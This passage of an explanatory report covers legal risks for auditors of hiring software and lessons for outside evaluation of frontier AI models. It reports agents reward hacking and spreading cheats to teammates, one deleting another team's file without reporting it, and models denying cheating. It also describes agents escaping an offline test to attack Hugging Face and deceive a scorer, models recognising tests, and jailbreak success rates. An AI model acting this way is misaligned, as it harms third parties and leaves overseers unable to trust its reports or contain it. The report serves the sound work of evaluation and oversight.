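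|---|---|---|
| Submits altered résumés through a paid account | Low | Breach of contract |
| Creates a fake account against the terms | Low for criminal charges; not fully settled | Breach of contract |
| Returns under a new account after the vendor has revoked access | Substantial | Breach of contract |
| Publishes the vendor's code or training videos | Usually not the main issue | Copyright, breach of confidence |
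| Publishes applicants' records | Usually not the main issue | Privacy law |

The third row reflects a 2016 appeals court decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A vendor that discovers an audit can therefore increase the auditor's legal risk by sending a cease-and-desist letter and closing the account.

Contract law remains the widest gap in auditors' protection. hiQ Labs sold employers predictions of which staff might leave, based on public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022 an appeals court found that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the computer-crime law, but that November a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The company accepted a $500,000 judgment. hiQ was a business, not an academic auditor, but LinkedIn's terms make no general exception for research.

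A company may struggle to win damages for losses caused by true criticism. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts and published critical reports. X sought damages for the loss of advertisers who had left after reading the reports. X had not claimed that the reports were defamatory, and the judge concluded that it was trying to punish the group for its speech.

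### Europe and Canada

European law gives auditors some rights that a contract cannot remove. Under the EU's software directive, someone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and any contract term that forbids this is void. This right fits software installed on a customer's computer better than the online services most vendors now sell, whose customers may never have a copy. The EU's trade secrets directive also allows people to study a publicly available product, unless they have a valid duty not to.

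Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has also let vetted researchers apply for internal data from very large online platforms, which include LinkedIn but not specialist hiring and proctoring vendors. Researchers who handle applicants' data must still comply with data-protection law.

EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt new protections against abusive lawsuits over public participation. In cross-border cases, courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early. This might not have ended a case like Linkletter's, since a claim with enough merit to survive in British Columbia is unlikely to be manifestly unfounded.

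Canada also has a copyright exception for research and criticism, called fair dealing, but Milman found that five of the six factors weighed against Linkletter. Cassels' *Supreme Court of British Columbia Dismisses First Anti-SLAPP Motion* (2022) concluded from the case that sharing a link to protected material can infringe copyright. A Canadian auditor who publishes measurements in their own words has a stronger position than one who republishes a vendor's materials, though a contract could still forbid the testing.

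### Proposals for a safe harbour

A legal safe harbour would protect auditors who follow agreed rules from lawsuits and prosecution over their research. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to write one into its terms for journalists and researchers, provided they protected users' privacy. A company can add a safe harbour without new legislation, but it can later change its terms again.

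Legislators have given the most protection to people who look for security flaws. In December 2025 Portugal exempted good-faith security researchers from punishment for certain computer offences, on conditions that include reporting flaws promptly. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy gives similar researchers some protection from prosecution. Neither was written for audits of bias or validity, which can find problems that are not security flaws, such as a personality score that changes with the file format.

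A safe harbour for audits of scoring systems would have to cover contract and copyright claims as well as computer crime. It would also need a rule about who qualifies. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Deborah Raji suggests an independent board to certify auditors and set standards, and a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit first. Certification would make it harder for a competitor to copy a model while claiming to do research. But it could exclude journalists, who carried out the tests of Retorio, MyInterview and Curious Thing. Protection based on conduct would include them. It could cover anyone who limits the burden on the system, protects personal data and publishes their methods, though a court might have to decide afterwards whether they had met those conditions.

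A vendor can close an auditor's account even if the auditor is immune from lawsuits. In 2024, the US Copyright Office advised against exempting research into bias in generative AI from a copyright rule, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over access to their services, not from the rule. An auditor who has lost access needs a right to test the system, or data from someone who still uses it.

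## Which lessons carry over to outside evaluation of frontier AI models?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop such models and sell access to them. Many customers now run them as agents, which work through a task in many steps and operate other software.

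People who evaluate frontier AI models from outside have much the same problem as auditors of hiring or credit software. They get only what any customer gets, or what the developer agrees to show them. But some auditing methods carry over better than others, because a hiring model returns a score, while a frontier model running as an agent can do much of what a person can do at a computer.

### Right once or right every time

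Rhea and colleagues submitted the same résumé twice to check whether the score stayed the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 18 language models answer correctly every time. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped them in families of four close variants, and put them to each model repeatedly. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

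The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. They solved every family when one success in four was enough, so the lower score reflects unreliability rather than an inability to do the tasks.

A single average can't show whether a model fails the same questions every time or fails at random. Suppose two models both average 97% correct, but model A always fails the same 3 questions in every 100, while model B has a 3% chance of failing each question.

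| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 97% | 97% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Right on all four tries | 97% | 88.5% |

A user can learn which tasks not to give model A, but nobody can predict when model B will fail. If an agent based on model B has to complete 20 steps in a row and any error ruins the task, it will succeed only 54% of the time.

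The figures from Kelly and colleagues do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This favours questions that models answer inconsistently, so the gap between single and repeated tries is probably smaller for easy questions not selected this way. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text should expect fewer errors.

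Evaluators of language models have an advantage over auditors of personality scores because many of their questions have known answers. Rhea and colleagues could show that a score was unstable but not which version was correct. Kelly and colleagues could also catch a model that would pass a stability test by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### With and without the safeguards

Kelly and colleagues used single questions without tools so that the results would reflect the model alone. A deployed product also has instructions, tools and filters, which was a reason to test hiring software as employers buy it. With frontier models, however, evaluators often have good reason to remove the product's protections before testing.

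The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), evaluators asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched for attacks outside that exercise. They turned off the classifiers designed to block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them. It carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

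Evaluators also switched off the safeguards for AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models solved a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

Testing a model without its safeguards can reveal a problem that testing the full product might miss. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 10% of runs and the safeguards block 95% of those attempts. An attempt will then succeed in 0.5% of the product's runs, so an evaluator who ran only the product 200 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing one succeed. An evaluator who tested the model alone would notice the attempts within a few dozen runs.

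But the evaluator can't work out how safe the product is by multiplying the two rates. The 95% applies to the attempts made in the test, and someone who wants to misuse the product will look for kinds of attempts that the safeguards miss. Customers also need to know how often the safeguards block legitimate work, which only a test of the finished product can show.

The product may also be a team of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, that tested whether reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check) spreads. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

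The habit also carried over to new work. On a different problem, where agents could not see teammates' submissions, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time would therefore underestimate cheating in a team. But Vaid's rates depend on the set-up. In the experiment that tested whether cheating starts without an example, the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round. A company that checks finished work in some other way might see less cheating.

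### One average, 25 scenarios

A pooled cheating rate can hide a scenario in which an agent nearly always cheats, just as Pymetrics's pooled results hid gaps in individual jobs. The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives each of 20 models a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

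OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. A model could score about 4% by cheating in one of every 25 runs of each scenario, or by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario should not use a model that always cheats in it, even if the model's average is low.

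Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as the average, so customers can look for such a pattern, but estimates from fewer runs are less certain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If a model never cheats in five runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its cheating rate still reaches 52%. Even the average for Claude Opus 5.5 has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than Claude Opus 5.5 in these scenarios, but it can't rank models whose scores differ by a point or two.

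A yes-or-no result gives even less information than an average. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Whether a model cheats at least once depends heavily on how many chances it gets. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 125 independent runs. "All five cheated" could therefore be true of models as different as the best and worst on Gray Swan's list.

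These rates also count only the cheating that evaluators notice. NIST, the US standards institute, used an automated tool to look for cheating in records of earlier tests, and people then checked each case of successful cheating the tool reported. NIST cautions that the tool can miss cases and that its counts are detections, not absolute claims about any model. If two models both cheat in 10% of runs, but evaluators catch 90% of one model's cheating and 50% of the other's, they will report 9% and 5%, and the model whose cheating is harder to detect will look more honest. Louisville's researchers had a similar problem because they could count only the cheating they saw on video.

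The average over attempts can mislead in a different way for deliberate misuse, because a person can keep trying. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

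Some attackers are much more skilled than others, so attempts are not independent. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. That is more than 1,200 messages per person on average, yet only 26% of participants succeeded at all. Many probably gave up early, but the result still suggests that a few people accounted for much of the success. An evaluator should therefore report what the best attackers achieved as well as the overall success rate.

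### Who can publish the findings?

Frontier developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Similar control by HireVue meant that an expert who thought the company had misrepresented its audit report could not quote it.

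Pymetrics's contracts with researchers are a better template. They gave the company 30 days to review a paper but no veto over its conclusions. An evaluator of a frontier model could ask for the same terms, plus the right to publish the model's version and a list of any tests the developer refused. These terms have to be in place before testing starts, because a developer that has seen bad results has less reason to agree to them.

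The right to publish matters even when every evaluator is honest. If each of four evaluators independently has a 30% chance of missing a real problem, the chance that at least one of them finds nothing wrong is 76%. A developer that can choose which report to release will therefore usually have a favourable one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for auditors, and want auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

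Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. That depends on who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external testing, which compares well with the hiring vendors whose websites had nothing on validation, but Google decides what the report includes.

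Gray Swan avoids part of this problem because it pays for its own public evaluations and runs them under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it still has a commercial reason not to offend them. The firms that audited hiring software for vendors had the same incentive, but in their case the vendors paid for the published audits themselves.

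### What black-box testing cannot establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues against relying on black-box access. An evaluator with only that access learns about the inputs they tried. They can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. They also learn little about why a failure occurred, which makes it hard to tell whether a fix will last.

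An evaluator with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer. This is more efficient than guessing. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model further. If a short round of training makes it explain something it had always refused to, the knowledge was already in the model, and someone who stole the model could extract it the same way. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

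Deeper access also helped auditors of scoring systems, as when Upstart's monitor searched for a fairer model. But Northeastern's auditors could not tell from reading pymetrics's code how the models would treat real applicants.

Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, would therefore audit the whole company. Auditors would look at its security, its decision-making and the models it uses internally, as well as the models it sells. The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

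- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can judge risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
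- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

By this standard, much of the auditing of hiring software would rank near the bottom. BABL AI reviewed calculations that pymetrics had done itself, and ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of its own fixes. Readers could at least learn from the levels how much an auditor had taken on trust, which they can't learn from the word "audit" alone.

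To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. They also want to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one already oversees the accounting firms that audit US public companies. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

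More than 40 people wrote the proposal, some of whom have an interest in more auditing because they work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models. Their argument still deserves consideration, but this interest makes the proposed checks on auditors more important. Without those checks, developers might pay for audits that have extensive access and produce careful reports but still avoid the hardest questions.

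### What governments can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it no longer has to rely on a developer's consent. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

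These powers are much stronger than anything the Barcelona auditors had when TalentClue would not explain its rankings. But they belong to the Commission, and journalists and university researchers cannot use them. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn the outcome without seeing the evidence, as happened with New York's inquiry into Apple Card.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exemption made sense for software that could not hurt anyone until a customer used it, but it is harder to defend for agents, which can cause harm during testing.

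The United States has no comparable federal law, and any future one would have to settle whether evaluators need a licence. Supporters of licensing can point to New York City, where people in the field could not agree on who counted as a legitimate auditor of hiring software. If evaluators have no licence to lose, one who always finds in the developer's favour may attract more business than a strict one. But licensing also lets the government decide who may evaluate, and a slow or politically hostile agency could keep out competent critics.

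Congress could require a licence only for evaluations that a developer uses to meet a legal duty, and leave everyone else free to test products on the market and publish the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest a somewhat similar system, with several tiers of accreditation for auditors. They would also legally protect good-faith research, provided auditors follow established practices. But if only accredited auditors could meet that condition, independent testers would be no better off than Linkletter was.

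### Where the comparison fails

An auditor can compare a personality score with the person's own answers, the opinions of people who know them or, eventually, their job performance. These measures are imperfect, but they exist for every applicant, and a few hundred people are often enough to estimate how closely the score matches them. A frontier model's most serious failures, however, may be too rare to appear in any sample of ordinary runs.

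If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who watches 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs. A company that runs the agent a million times a day would see about 100 cases daily. Even 30,000 runs would be enough only if the test resembled real use. If the agent misbehaves only in a situation that the evaluator didn't think of, more runs of the same test won't help.

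Evaluators therefore search for failures as well as sampling ordinary behaviour. They invite people to attack the model, or build situations designed to elicit misconduct. Finding one failure proves that it can happen, just as Schellmann's German interviews proved that software could score nonsense. Finding none is hard to interpret, because the result depends on how hard and how cleverly the evaluators looked. The search also can't show how often failures occur in ordinary use, since the evaluators chose situations where they expected trouble.

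Testing can itself do harm. Kline and colleagues' invented applicants took up some of employers' time, but AI agents under test can attack outside systems. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an environment that should have kept them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents in a UK safety evaluation had also taken unauthorised actions online.

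For its later test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used other language models to simulate the whole environment, so the agent's attacks could not reach a real target. But a simulation may contain mistakes or oddities that real systems don't, and these might change how the agent behaves. Evaluators can't check for this by repeating the dangerous parts of the test on the open internet.

An oddity may also show a model that it is being tested. The pymetrics model cannot tell an auditor from an applicant, but language models used for hiring often recognise an audit when asked about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* has a section on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test) and deliberate underperformance.

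If a model cheats in 10% of real tasks but recognises half of its tests and doesn't cheat in those, evaluators will measure a rate of 5%. The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test, which evaluators can't observe directly. They can ask the model, but one that conceals cheating might also conceal that it recognises tests.

A secret account can catch a vendor that gives auditors special treatment, because the vendor has to recognise auditors to treat them differently. It is less useful with frontier models, since the model may recognise that a task is a test, whoever submits it. Evaluators could instead take tasks from real use, with customers' permission and private details removed, and compare the model's behaviour in the test with what it originally did. Developers and their customers hold the records of real use, so an outsider would need their agreement or a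 regulator's order to run the comparison.
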